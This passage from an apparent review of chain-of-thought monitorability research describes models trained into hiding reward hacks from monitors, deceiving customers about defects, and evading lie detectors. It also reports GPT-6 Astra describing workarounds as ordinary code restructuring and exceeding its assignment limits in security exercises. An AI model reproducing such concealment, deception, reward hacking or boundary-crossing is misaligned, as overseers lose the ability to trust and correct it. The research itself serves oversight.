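These traces did conceal things, but reward never selected them for doing so, so concealment was not their function in the historical sense. The effect may be specific to certain models. When Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B the same way, it learned to deceive customers but not to disguise its reasoning, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to do neither.

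### Making traces more informative

Anwar and colleagues tried to repair both damaged models with the reward for informative traces described earlier. This reward is high when an output is more probable after its own trace than after the other traces in the group.

In the formula P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), this reward changes the first factor, the probability of writing each trace. The penalty against private codes keeps the second factor, the probability of each output after a given trace, close to its starting value. A cap limits the reward for traces that are already informative, so training focuses on the least informative ones.

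The repair used no task reward and no monitor verdicts, so the model could not learn from it what a particular monitor misses. In this respect it resembles having to justify oneself to an audience whose views are unknown, the condition in which the students Tetlock studied thought in more complex ways.

The theory behind the reward comes from an earlier paper. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, split the information that a trace carries about the output into two parts:

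information about the output = information about the monitored property + information about the rest of the output

A trace can improve a monitor's accuracy only if the first part is above zero, and by at most √(2 × that part). If the trace carries 0.02 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) about whether a program cheats, it can raise the best possible monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. The reward increases the total, so the part a monitor needs may not grow. A trace might accurately predict a program's layout and variable names without revealing whether the program cheats.

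A monitor can also fail to use information that the trace contains. It may incorrectly predict the output from the trace, or predict the output correctly but misjudge it. A copy of the model used as the monitor avoids the first error, because it assigns the same probabilities to outputs as the model does, but it can still make the second.

The table shows how the repair changed the cheating model. The limit is how much the outputs that follow a given trace may change, so a lower number is stricter.

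| Training | Runs | Reward hacks | Correct programs | Hacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 1 | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward, limit 0.2 | 3 | 43.9% | 38.2% | 26.6% | 4.3% |
| Information reward, limit 0.4 | 5 | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Information reward, limit 0.5 | 3 | 20.5% | 30.4% | 40.5% | 14.9% |
| Information reward, limit 1.0 | 3 | 32.8% | 38.5% | 54.5% | 11.8% |
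| Information reward, no limit | 3 | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Anwar and colleagues chose the 0.4 limit from measurements made during training, before testing on new problems. With this limit, reward hacks fell to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of those that remained and raised false alarms on 3.9% of the other programs.

The version with no limit produced the fewest hacks and tied for the highest share of hacks caught, but it was the worst in practice. About 69% of its programs were neither hacks nor correct, so training had mostly replaced cheating with ordinary failure. Only 132 of the monitor's 567 flags (23%) were for actual hacks, compared with 369 of 477 (77%) when the limit was 0.4.

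The repair helped mainly by reducing cheating, and less by improving detection. Hacks that the monitor missed fell from 85% of all programs before the repair to 17% afterwards. With the same reduction in cheating, but with the monitor still catching only 1.4% of hacks, the figure would have been 26%.

### Revelation and replacement

Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways a trace can become more informative. In revelation, the model behaves as before but now discloses in the trace what it is doing. In replacement, the model changes both its trace and its behaviour. The reward doesn't favour either, so the result depends on which combinations of trace and behaviour the model can already produce.

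To find out which had happened, they swapped traces between the damaged model and its repaired versions. The damaged model wrote correct programs 12.0% of the time from its own traces and 47.6% of the time from the repaired models' traces, almost as often as the repaired models did from their own (48.2%). The repaired models wrote correct programs only 10.8% of the time from the damaged model's traces.

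The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the new traces, which points to replacement. Anwar and colleagues suggest that the damaged model could already produce a clear trace more easily with correct code than with a hack. The remaining hacks were also easier to catch, which is consistent with some revelation.

This exchange is also some of the best evidence that a trace can be part of a model's computation even when a monitor can learn nothing from it. The damaged model's traces were useless for detecting cheating, yet changing the trace quadrupled the model's rate of correct programs.

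The customer-support model changed in both ways too. With the limit at 0.4, denials of known defects fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5%. In scenarios where the model deceived both before and after the repair, the monitor's detection rate rose from 38.6% to 92.6%, so the improvement wasn't just a result of the model deceiving in easier cases. The fall in denials is less certain, with a standard error of 11 percentage points. With no limit, the model admitted the defect every time.

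The same method partly repaired the traces that a length penalty had compressed. On GPQA-Diamond, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered 24% of the lost score and just over a quarter of the lost accuracy. The size of the recovery is uncertain because of the inconsistent ratings mentioned earlier. In another table in the paper, the repaired model averages 3.465 on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below the 3.480 reported before the repair.

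Repairing a damaged model does not show whether the damage would return if the developer resumed the original training. In the earlier paper, Anwar and colleagues tested prevention by adding the information reward while the model was still training for task success and against a monitor. They report that it prevented concealment and reduced reward hacking. They also compared it with a reward for traces that led the monitor to the right verdict, which requires knowing the true answer for every attempt. The information reward could preserve monitorability equally well without those answers.

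### Rewarding models for disclosing an influence

A developer can also reverse the monitor penalty and reward traces that reveal something. Fu and colleagues did this in October 2026 with prompts that contained some influence on the answer, such as a suggested answer, an added medical finding, or a reason to deceive or underperform. A language model judged whether the answer showed the behaviour that the influence encouraged. The reward depended on this judgement and on a separate judgement of whether the trace gave the influence as a reason and committed to that behaviour.

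| | Trace credits the influence | Trace doesn't credit it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer shows the encouraged behaviour | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't show it | −2 | 0 |

They compared this with two imitation methods. Both used a copy of the original model that was given extra instructions to explain what part the influence had played. One method trained the model on the copy's responses, and the other used the copy's token probabilities to guide the model's own traces.

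Fu and colleagues tested three models of 4 to 24 billion weights with three monitors, in 27 combinations of model, monitor and method. They scored each combination using an upper and a lower bound on how many influenced answers the monitor catches. The upper-bound score rose in all 27 combinations and the lower-bound score rose in 26.

Scores generally rose, but by very different amounts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, reinforcement learning raised Mistral Small 3.2 from 45.8 to 76.3 out of 100 on the first score and from 36.6 to 61.6 on the second. With the same monitor, Qwen3.5-9B gained only 0.8 and 0.1 points. None of the three test monitors had supplied the rewards during training, so the improvement extended beyond the model that did. But Fu and colleagues trained each version with a single random seed and didn't test models instructed to hide their reasons.

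As a side effect, the reward can also encourage the model to follow the influence. Suppose that, when the model does so, its trace says so with probability d. Its average reward for following is then 4d − 2(1 − d) = 6d − 2, while ignoring the influence in both answer and trace earns 0. Following therefore earns more once d exceeds one third. For prompts that encourage deception, this means training can favour openly reasoned deception over honesty. The monitorability scores wouldn't reveal this, since they measure how well a monitor detects the behaviour, not how often it occurs.

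Yan and Hewitt found another way to get disclosure that doesn't require knowing the cheat in advance. A language model looked at attempts from a training run, together with their rewards, and guessed what the reward favoured. The researchers then added this guess to the prompt during training. Monitorability rose by an average of 42 or 24 percentage points, depending on the measure, and the trained model explicitly discussed the flawed reward in its traces. The flawed reward stayed in place, so this method makes cheating easier to see but doesn't remove the incentive to cheat.

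### Training against detectors of deception

A monitor can look at the network's internal activity instead of the text. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when a lie detector of this kind influences training. They built 65,000 examples, each with a prompt that supplied some facts, a user's question about them, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asked whether anything unusual had happened.

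The researchers trained a lie detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie earned a reward of 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. These rewards simulate a developer's cheaper human raters, who prefer a pleasing lie unless the detector warns them. Although the detector scored answers rather than reasoning traces, the model could avoid the penalty by behaving better or by evading detection, as it could with a monitor.

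With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. When the detector caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, more than 85% of the model's answers were deceptive. In one run, the detector caught 57% of lies, and 93% of the model's answers were lies. In another, the detector caught 95%, and 8% of the answers were lies.

If the detector catches a share t of lies, a model that lies at random earns 2(1 − t) − t, or 2 − 3t, on average. That beats the 1 it would earn for honesty only when t is below one third. The models kept lying when the original detector caught far more than a third of lies, because training had led them to lies that the detector tended to miss.

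Two other training choices reduced deception. One was a larger penalty for drifting from an honest reference model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The other was DPO, an algorithm that learns from a fixed set of paired answers. The model never tries out its own answers during training, so it has little chance to discover which lies the detector misses. Its deception rate stayed below 25% with realistic detectors.

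Reasoning models are hard to train under these safer conditions because reinforcement learning relies on the model's own attempts. Cundy and Gleave also note that developers of reasoning models increasingly use weak penalties for drift. Zhou and Tao used a very weak one in their experiment. They point to earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which the model became honest once the drift penalty and the detector penalty were both strong enough.

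It is unclear how these results change with model size. Cundy and Gleave found no clear trend between 1 and 8 billion parameters, and all their models had already received some honesty training. They expect internal detectors to become more accurate in larger models, which should favour honesty. But they also expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, so a handful of undetected lies might teach them evasion. Anwar and colleagues repaired a model with 120 billion parameters, but they had produced its failures on purpose. They leave open whether the method works on failures that arise naturally in stronger models.

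## Tests of whether answers depend on traces and whether traces name their causes

In a training experiment, researchers choose the reward and watch how the traces change. More often they have only a finished model that someone else trained, and must test it to learn what its traces do. Some tests alter the trace and check whether the answer changes, which shows how far the answer depends on the trace. Others alter the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the trace mentions the change. Fu and colleagues describe these as tests of dependence and of disclosure. A trace can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

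### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the trace

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four trace edits that later studies still use: cutting the trace off early, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue, rewording the text, and replacing it with dots. The study sampled 100 short traces for each question in eight multiple-choice sets, using an assistant model with 175 billion weights.

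In one algebra question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures in its trace and reached the right answer, 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model then calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. Its answer to this question therefore depended on the trace.

Cutting a trace short often didn't change the model's answer. Lanham and colleagues made the model answer after each sentence of a trace and counted how often that answer differed from the one it gave after the whole trace. The table shows the average over all the cutting points for five of the eight sets. A score of 0 would mean the answer was the same wherever the trace stopped.

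| Questions | Dependence on the trace | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic questions from a civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 68% | 71% |
| Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | 66% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 96% | 96% |

The model could already answer the science questions, so the trace could add little. On the logic questions, traces changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point, so the changes must have hurt about as often as they helped. The fact that answers depend on a trace therefore doesn't show that outcome reward would favour the trace.

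Replacing the trace with dots did not improve accuracy, which is evidence against hidden computation at the extra positions in this model. Rewording the trace made little difference, which is evidence against a private code. These results may not hold for newer models, since Brauer and colleagues found that some of them benefit from filler. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their traces on most of the tasks.

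They present each edit as a way to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness, not as proof of faithfulness. A model could settle on its answer before writing anything and still describe accurately how it got there. A trace can also be necessary for the answer and still be wrong. In the grade-school mathematics experiments of *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), the accuracy of models with swapped traces collapsed only when the problems got large. The paper concludes that a necessary trace may still give the reader the wrong derivation.

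Cutting a trace short also doesn't show which parts of it the model used. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) compares this with a problem psychologists had when studying people who think aloud while solving puzzles. What someone says may not reflect how they reasoned, so the psychologists classified each remark as a mental operation and checked it against an independent record of the process. The corresponding test for a model would be to change the outcome of a single checking step and see whether the answer changes accordingly. The paper's data give some reason to expect different results for different parts of a trace, because checking steps were associated with correct answers, while logical coherence appeared in almost every trace, whether or not the answer was correct.

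### Adding a hint to the prompt

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) and later Chen, Benton and colleagues used biasing cues and hints to test whether traces name the causes of answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that reasoning models acknowledged some kinds of hint as rarely as 25% of the time.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) combines the two kinds of test. It takes responses that failed a hint test and replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the paper counts the original trace as faithful, arguing that a trace can be faithful without naming the hint. This is reasonable if "faithful" means that the answer depended on the trace. For example, a hint may lead a model to look harder for arguments in favour of one option, and those arguments may then decide the answer. But a reader can't learn from such a trace why the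 model looked for those arguments.

Because neither kind of test measures faithfulness directly, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) recommends using several tests together.

### Traces that compute and traces that rationalise

In another 2025 paper, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues proposed an explanation for the failures in hint tests. They distinguish a trace the model uses to compute its answer from one that rationalises an answer it has already worked out internally. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing any steps, so a trace that leaves out the hint may be a rationalisation. When a task is too long for a single pass, the model has to write steps that a monitor can read. They therefore claim that necessary traces are easier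 to monitor, and in their experiments models had trouble hiding their reasoning on tasks that required written steps.

Bürger and colleagues replied in October 2026 that a trace may be necessary for the answer without being necessary for the thing the monitor is looking for. They replace the two categories with four levels, which they illustrate with a model that cheats on a programming task:

- At Level 0, the answer may not need a trace at all. Both the task and the cheat are simple, and the model just writes the expected test results into its program.
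- At Level 1, the answer needs a trace. The model has to reason at length to see that it can't solve the task honestly, but it can then decide to copy the test results without writing a plan.
- At Level 2, the model can't process the monitored property separately from the trace. The possibility of cheating affects its reasoning about the task at various points, though no passage is about cheating.
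- At Level 3.m, the model must devote at least m consecutive passes through the network mainly to the monitored property, as it would if the cheat itself needed careful planning.

Bürger and colleagues think Emmons and colleagues very likely ran their experiments at Level 3.m, which would explain their near-perfect results. Bürger's group expects monitoring to work at that level when m is large, provided that nobody has trained the traces to look innocent and the model has little control over what it writes. This remains a hypothesis, since the group's own experiments cover only the lower three levels.

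### Counting influences that the trace leaves out

To show that traces leave out an influence, one first has to know how often the influence was there. Researchers calculate a minimum for facts about a patient in the same way as for hints. If a fact raises the rate of some diagnosis from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of those diagnoses that owes something to it is at least

(0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 0.5

Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction. If the traces name the fact as a reason in only 10% of those diagnoses, the score is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. A score of 1 would mean that the traces named it at least as often as the minimum of 50%. The method comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues.

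The share is a minimum because a model may use a fact it didn't need. Bürger and colleagues imagine a model that relies on a certain laboratory value whenever it has one and is then always right, but is right half the time without it. The formula gives 0.5, although the value influenced every diagnosis.

The calculation also applies only to large numbers of responses. Removing the fact and seeing whether the answer changes isn't a reliable test of a single response, because models choose their words partly at random and the answer could change by chance. Two identical traces could therefore receive opposite labels. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because even an irrelevant change to the prompt can alter an early word and thereby change the rest of the trace.

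In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to assign patients to one of ten thyroid conditions using up to 22 facts about them, such as age, sex and hormone levels. The researchers deleted one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version of each prompt. They used half of the traces to select facts that raised the rate of the correct diagnosis by more than 0.08, and the other half to calculate the score. Using the same traces for both would have favoured facts whose influence looked large by luck, making the scores too low.

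To find the cases in which the model needed the trace, they made it answer immediately after the words "The final answer is:" and applied the 0.01 threshold described earlier. In those cases, a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24% of the correct answers, compared with the 19% already mentioned for the patient's sex. The traces almost never gave either as a reason, so both scores were close to zero.

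A language model classified each trace by whether it merely repeated a fact or used it in the reasoning, because models often begin by restating the whole record. Its labels matched human labels in 93% to 95% of checks. In a second medical task with 48 possible diagnoses, the traces again mentioned the influence of age and sex too rarely.

These results refute the simplest version of the claim about necessary traces, in which a trace only has to be necessary for the answer. They don't quite rule out rationalisation, because a model that can't answer at once may still find the diagnosis halfway through its trace and spend the rest defending it. A model forced to answer immediately may also do worse than it could if it had practised answering that way.

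Bürger and colleagues partly addressed this by testing whether the unmentioned facts entered only at the end. They took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the earliest point at which its forced answer stopped changing. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt but held the network's stored activity for the trace fixed, so that the new information could affect the answer only directly. This direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must have come through the writing of the trace, even though the text didn't mention these facts, so by this test the failures reach Level 2.

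There are more innocent explanations than concealment. Normal ranges for laboratory values may differ between men and women, so a model could use the right range without saying why. The patient's sex might also influence many small judgements, or the network might reason about it explicitly without writing that reasoning down. We can't tell from the experiment which of these explanations is right.

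It is also limited because the tasks were harmless stand-ins for misbehaviour and the largest model had 31 billion parameters. The score leaves out specificity, so a model that claimed to have used every fact in the record would get full marks. In ordinary hint tests, two of the smaller models sometimes followed the hint when they wrote a trace but not when they answered immediately, so some failures in those tests may not be rationalisations of a choice the model had already made.

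### How much a monitor's success proves

The same arithmetic is less informative when a monitor does well. Suppose a monitor flags 70 of 100 responses that give the diagnosis in the example above, and the fact in the prompt caused at least 50 of the 100. The flags may include all 50 of the caused responses, or all 50 of the others and only 20 of the caused ones. These cases correspond to Fu and colleagues' upper and lower bounds, so the monitor detects between 40% and 100% of the caused responses.

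This gap comes from not knowing which responses the fact caused, so closing it takes a better choice of test rather than more data. If the model never gives the target answer without the hint, then the hint caused every target answer given with it, and the two bounds meet at the share the monitor flags. Researchers can come close to this condition by hinting at answers that the model would otherwise hardly ever choose.

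The bounds also make the thyroid result more reliable than it might seem. For traces that mention an influence 10% of the time, the upper bound is 20% and the lower bound is 0. A low score based on the upper bound therefore establishes a failure, but failure is still possible with a high score.

Fu and colleagues count an answer as caused by an intervention only if the answer would have been different without it. The imagined laboratory value that the model used every time but needed only half the time would therefore count as a cause in half the cases. Guan and colleagues independently published equivalent bounds in a research note on 20 October 2026.

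### What the thinking mentions and the answer omits

Most reasoning models write a visible explanation as well as a trace, so a model can mention a hint in either place. Young compared the two in 12 openly released models. The models answered 498 questions, each with one of six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, a pattern in earlier answers or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young searched the traces and explanations in these responses separately for words connected with the hint.

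| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would miss about two thirds of these cases, compared with 11.8% for someone who also read the traces. The hint was mentioned only in the trace in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash, but in 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 answers mentioned a hint, though 93% of its traces did. The kind of hint also mattered. Models that followed the professor mentioned this in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time, while those that stayed consistent with an earlier answer usually mentioned it only in the trace.

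The percentages come from a crude keyword search. The search terms included "consistent" for appeals to consistency and "sequence" for patterns, but both words also turn up in ordinary reasoning. A trace of several thousand tokens has many more chances to contain such a word than a short answer does. The search also misses mentions that use different words. In a companion study, Young found that the choice of method for classifying traces could change measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points.

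There is also no way to know how many of the 10,506 answers the hints caused, because Young counted every response that matched the hint, including those in which the model would have made the same mistake without it. In those cases, not mentioning the hint may be accurate.

Young argues that mentions of the hint in the answer alone are rare enough to show a systematic, one-way pattern. They made up 0.5% of cases, compared with the 4.0% expected if mentions in the trace and the answer were unrelated. This shows that a model that mentions the hint in its answer has nearly always mentioned it in the trace. It doesn't show that models leave out of their answers hints they mentioned in their traces more often than their overall rates would suggest, because the same calculation predicts 6,194 cases with a mention only in the trace, and there were 5,820. The solid finding is that about 88% of traces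 and about 33% of answers contained the words counted as mentions.

### Answers that come before the reasoning ends

Hint tests measure what a trace leaves out about the prompt. A trace can also leave out how confident the model already is. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B by predicting each model's final answer from partial traces in three ways. The first used a probe that read the network's internal activity. The second cut the trace short and forced the model to answer immediately. The third used a monitor, another language model that read the partial trace and identified which answer it had reached, if any.

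On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were often right from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace. If a probe stayed at 80% throughout while the monitor climbed steadily from 20% to 80%, the score would be about 0.6. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The gap between the two benchmarks was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 0.435 and 0.227.

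They call the reasoning "performative" when the model continues to deliberate in its trace after it has become confident. In one example, which asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe's confidence was above 90% before the trace began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times.

But a model can be confident in an answer and still be genuinely checking it. In another example, DeepSeek-R1 at first leaned towards an answer about computer code that would have been right in Python 2. Late in the trace it noticed that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched answers. The monitor's instructions also widened the gap, because they allowed it to withhold an answer until the text gave it enough evidence. It would therefore lag behind a model that had a strong guess and was still comparing options.

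When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy, so most of the text added little accuracy. Some of the missing 3% may be due to the probe's errors, but if the later text produced even part of it, outcome reward without a length penalty would favour writing all of the text. Computation could then be the function of the later text, even though that text is useless on most of the questions where it appears.

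Signs of a change of mind, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, made up 2.0% of the steps in traces where the model was confident throughout, with the probe staying above 90%, and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that such moments reflect real uncertainty. The difference is some evidence for that, but if phrases like "wait" always marked a real change of mind, they should almost never appear in the confident traces. The researchers also looked for changes in the probe's reading shortly before or after these moments, but the results were mixed, varying with the model, the questions and the settings.

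A probe that predicts the answer may not have found a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that a network about to write a name must already contain what it needs to write it. They tested Qwen3.5-4B on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before the model's reasoning first named a wrong candidate, a probe could identify that candidate 96.6% of the time. A similar probe trained to find the model's eventual answer was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Even in the conclusion, a probe could not identify the eventual answer sixteen tokens before the model wrote it, but could do so 85.7% of the time one token before.

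A probe might therefore pick up the next word rather than a settled choice, but this doesn't seem to explain the results for easy questions. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B writing a normal reasoning trace on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to read with a probe than the next candidate. That setting is closer to *Reasoning Theater*, where forced answers, which need no probe, also showed the same contrast between easy and hard questions. Han and colleagues changed the model, task and type of probe all at once, so they can't say which change reversed the result.

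Li and colleagues found a related problem in their study of security flaws. Their probes could detect from the network's activity whether a trace contained a given reasoning step, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The network had just read the trace, so its activity may have reflected that reading rather than the computation that produced the answer. Altering the activity gave better evidence. Removing the direction that one probe relied on changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for randomly chosen directions.

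Other work supports the general idea that models commit to an answer early. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) cut traces short to label each step by whether the model had no guess, a passing guess or its final one. Probes could then locate where the final guess began in several families of models. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared cutting traces at steps it classed as confabulated with cutting them at matched ordinary steps. Cutting at the confabulated steps more often left the answer as good as before or better, which suggests that many of those steps came after the model had settled on an answer.

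That paper also found that, across its tasks, the traces that helped the models most tended to reveal least about how the answer was forming. This is some evidence against the view that necessary traces are easier to monitor, but problems that involve planning a route through a graph accounted for much of the pattern, so it may not be general. The pattern does fit the finding that DeepSeek-R1's usefulness to a reader depends on the kind of question as well as its difficulty.

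### Why a test score doesn't reveal the training that produced it

Every test in this section examines a model after training. This can show what a trace does now, but identifying its function in the historical sense also requires knowing why training kept it. A test score may not reveal that, because different training histories can produce the same score.

When a trace follows a hint without mentioning it, the omission could have several causes. Outcome reward may never have encouraged the model to mention hints. A length penalty may have removed the mention to save tokens, or a monitor penalty may have discouraged it. The model may also never have had the habit, since people who use a tip don't always say so in writing. The cause of a long derivation that has no effect on the answer is just as unclear. The derivation could be left over from imitating textbooks, or a process reward could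 have favoured it.

Scores also vary widely without any difference in training. Lanham and colleagues' single model scored from 0.02 to 0.44 depending on the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 scored from 0.012 to 0.417 on a different measure. One model may score higher than another because it found the questions harder. Scores also depend on how researchers ask for the reasoning. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), corrupting the reasoning changed answers much more often when the question had been broken into parts than when the model wrote an ordinary trace.

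This makes it risky to infer a training effect from a comparison such as Young's, in which the 12 models differ in size, data and reward. Young suggests, but doesn't test, that rewarding only answers may teach models to leave hints out of the answer, where they might look suspicious, and keep them in the trace, where they help. An automatic check for correctness wouldn't penalize an answer for looking suspicious, so the explanation requires a grader that reads the answer and does. The traces may also have been graded. The safety model used to train R1 scored its traces as well as its answers, and R1 was among the models most likely to mention a hint in both.

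Boppana and colleagues argue, more cautiously, that outcome reward generally favours traces that are relevant and not plainly false, because such traces help with the answer. It doesn't favour brevity or telling the reader early what the model has concluded. That would explain why traces are long, stay on topic and give the answer late. They admit that it explains traces that rationalise less well.

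To identify the pressure, someone would have to run the same tests on models that started from the same weights, practised on the same tasks and differed in only one term of the reward. The small training experiments could do this because the researchers controlled the whole training process. For a large model, the developer would usually have to do it, since outsiders seldom have the training tasks, the graders and the copies of the model saved during training.

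## What developers and evaluators report about frontier models

Outsiders depend on what developers measure and publish about the largest models. OpenAI has published detailed results for several of its models, but most of those results compare one generation with the next. The data, the network and the rewards usually all change between generations, so the results seldom show which change affected the traces.

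### Thirteen tests of monitorability

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI assembled 13 evaluations in which one model does a task and a second, the monitor, answers a question about what it did. OpenAI later applied the same tests to GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release, describes three kinds:

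- In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the model's surroundings, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
- Process tests use problems with few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts something about the output that the researchers can check separately, such as whether a program cheats.

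According to the survey *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), monitors that read the trace did substantially better in nearly all settings than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Guan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not materially reduce monitorability. This would be expected if outcome reward does little to encourage or discourage most of what a monitor looks for.

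Monitors generally did better when models thought for longer. A developer can therefore use a smaller model, let it think longer, and get the same capability with a trace that is easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues call the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Xiong and colleagues found that a higher limit on response length lowered monitorability, but they changed the limit during training, whereas Guan and colleagues changed how long finished models thought.

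### A fall between two generations

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, states that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, the monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most trace lengths, both when it could read only the trace and when it could read everything. It did better on Astra when it could read only actions and answers.

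Most of the loss came from shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Astra also produced empty or nearly empty traces more often. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when longer traces of equal length were compared. But the traces users get differ in length. At the medium thinking-effort setting, Astra's traces were much shorter than Sol's, and its scores were lower on almost every test.

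In two tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its traces were long. One test concerned destructive actions, and the other used health questions accompanied by a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasons in its trace looked independent of that opinion, much as they would in a justification. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged such influences more often than Sol's did. In most of the open models that Young tested, the trace acknowledged influences more often than the final answer did.

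The two models' wording also differed on coding tasks that no honest program could pass. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more plainly described it as bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning but not necessarily evidence of deliberate obfuscation. It attributes most of that particular gap to the monitor's cutoff between suspicious and innocent traces.

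Some of the differences are weak evidence about the models themselves. When OpenAI's staff read individual cases, they found that the monitor had sometimes misunderstood Sol's behaviour, and that on one test Astra scored better only because it was worse at hiding a violation. The monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, so it read traces in its own style when judging Sol and a newer model's traces when judging Astra. This may have made Sol look easier to monitor. Repeating the comparison with another developer's monitor would help to settle this.

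### Longer problems without a trace

Astra can also do much more without writing a trace. OpenAI tested this by preventing it from reasoning before it answered. Some tasks required an immediate number, so it couldn't move its working into the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, measured the same ability with competition mathematics. AISI's score is the length of problem, in minutes of human work, that a model solves half the time. The table shows this result alongside tests of how well models follow instructions about the wording of their traces.

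| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem length solved half the time without a trace (AISI) | not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Instructions about the trace followed (AISI) | not given | 48% | 93% |
| Instructions followed in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |

AISI warns that the 30.9-minute figure may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training. If the increase is real, it weakens the main reason for expecting informative traces, because Astra needs to write out its reasoning for fewer problems than Sol did. Serial depth has reportedly changed little since GPT-4, so much of the gain probably comes from using that depth better. However, minutes of human work are only a rough guide to the number of dependent steps.

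The serial argument still seems to hold for long problems. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could conceal reasoning that a task required it to write out. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work in such cases.

### Compressed wording and talk about graders

AISI could generally understand Astra's traces, but found them more compressed than those of Sol or GPT-5.5, with more unclear phrases. Some of these phrases, such as OpenAI's names for risk levels in its cyber security rules, would probably make sense to a reader who knew the context. AISI tested single exchanges, but has preliminary evidence that the traces become less legible later in a task with many steps. A year earlier, all five models that Emmons and colleagues graded came close to full marks for legibility, though on a different scale and with different questions.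 The compressed wording could come from a length penalty or from imitating earlier models' traces.

Outside evaluators may not see the trace at all. OpenAI's public interface provides summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in AISI's longest simulated security tasks.

Astra's traces still contain things that a model under pressure to look innocent would be expected to leave out. AISI ran simulated security exercises in which the model could attack systems outside its assignment. In a set of runs chosen because such attacks were likely, Astra considered the limits of its assignment in every trace and often went beyond them anyway.

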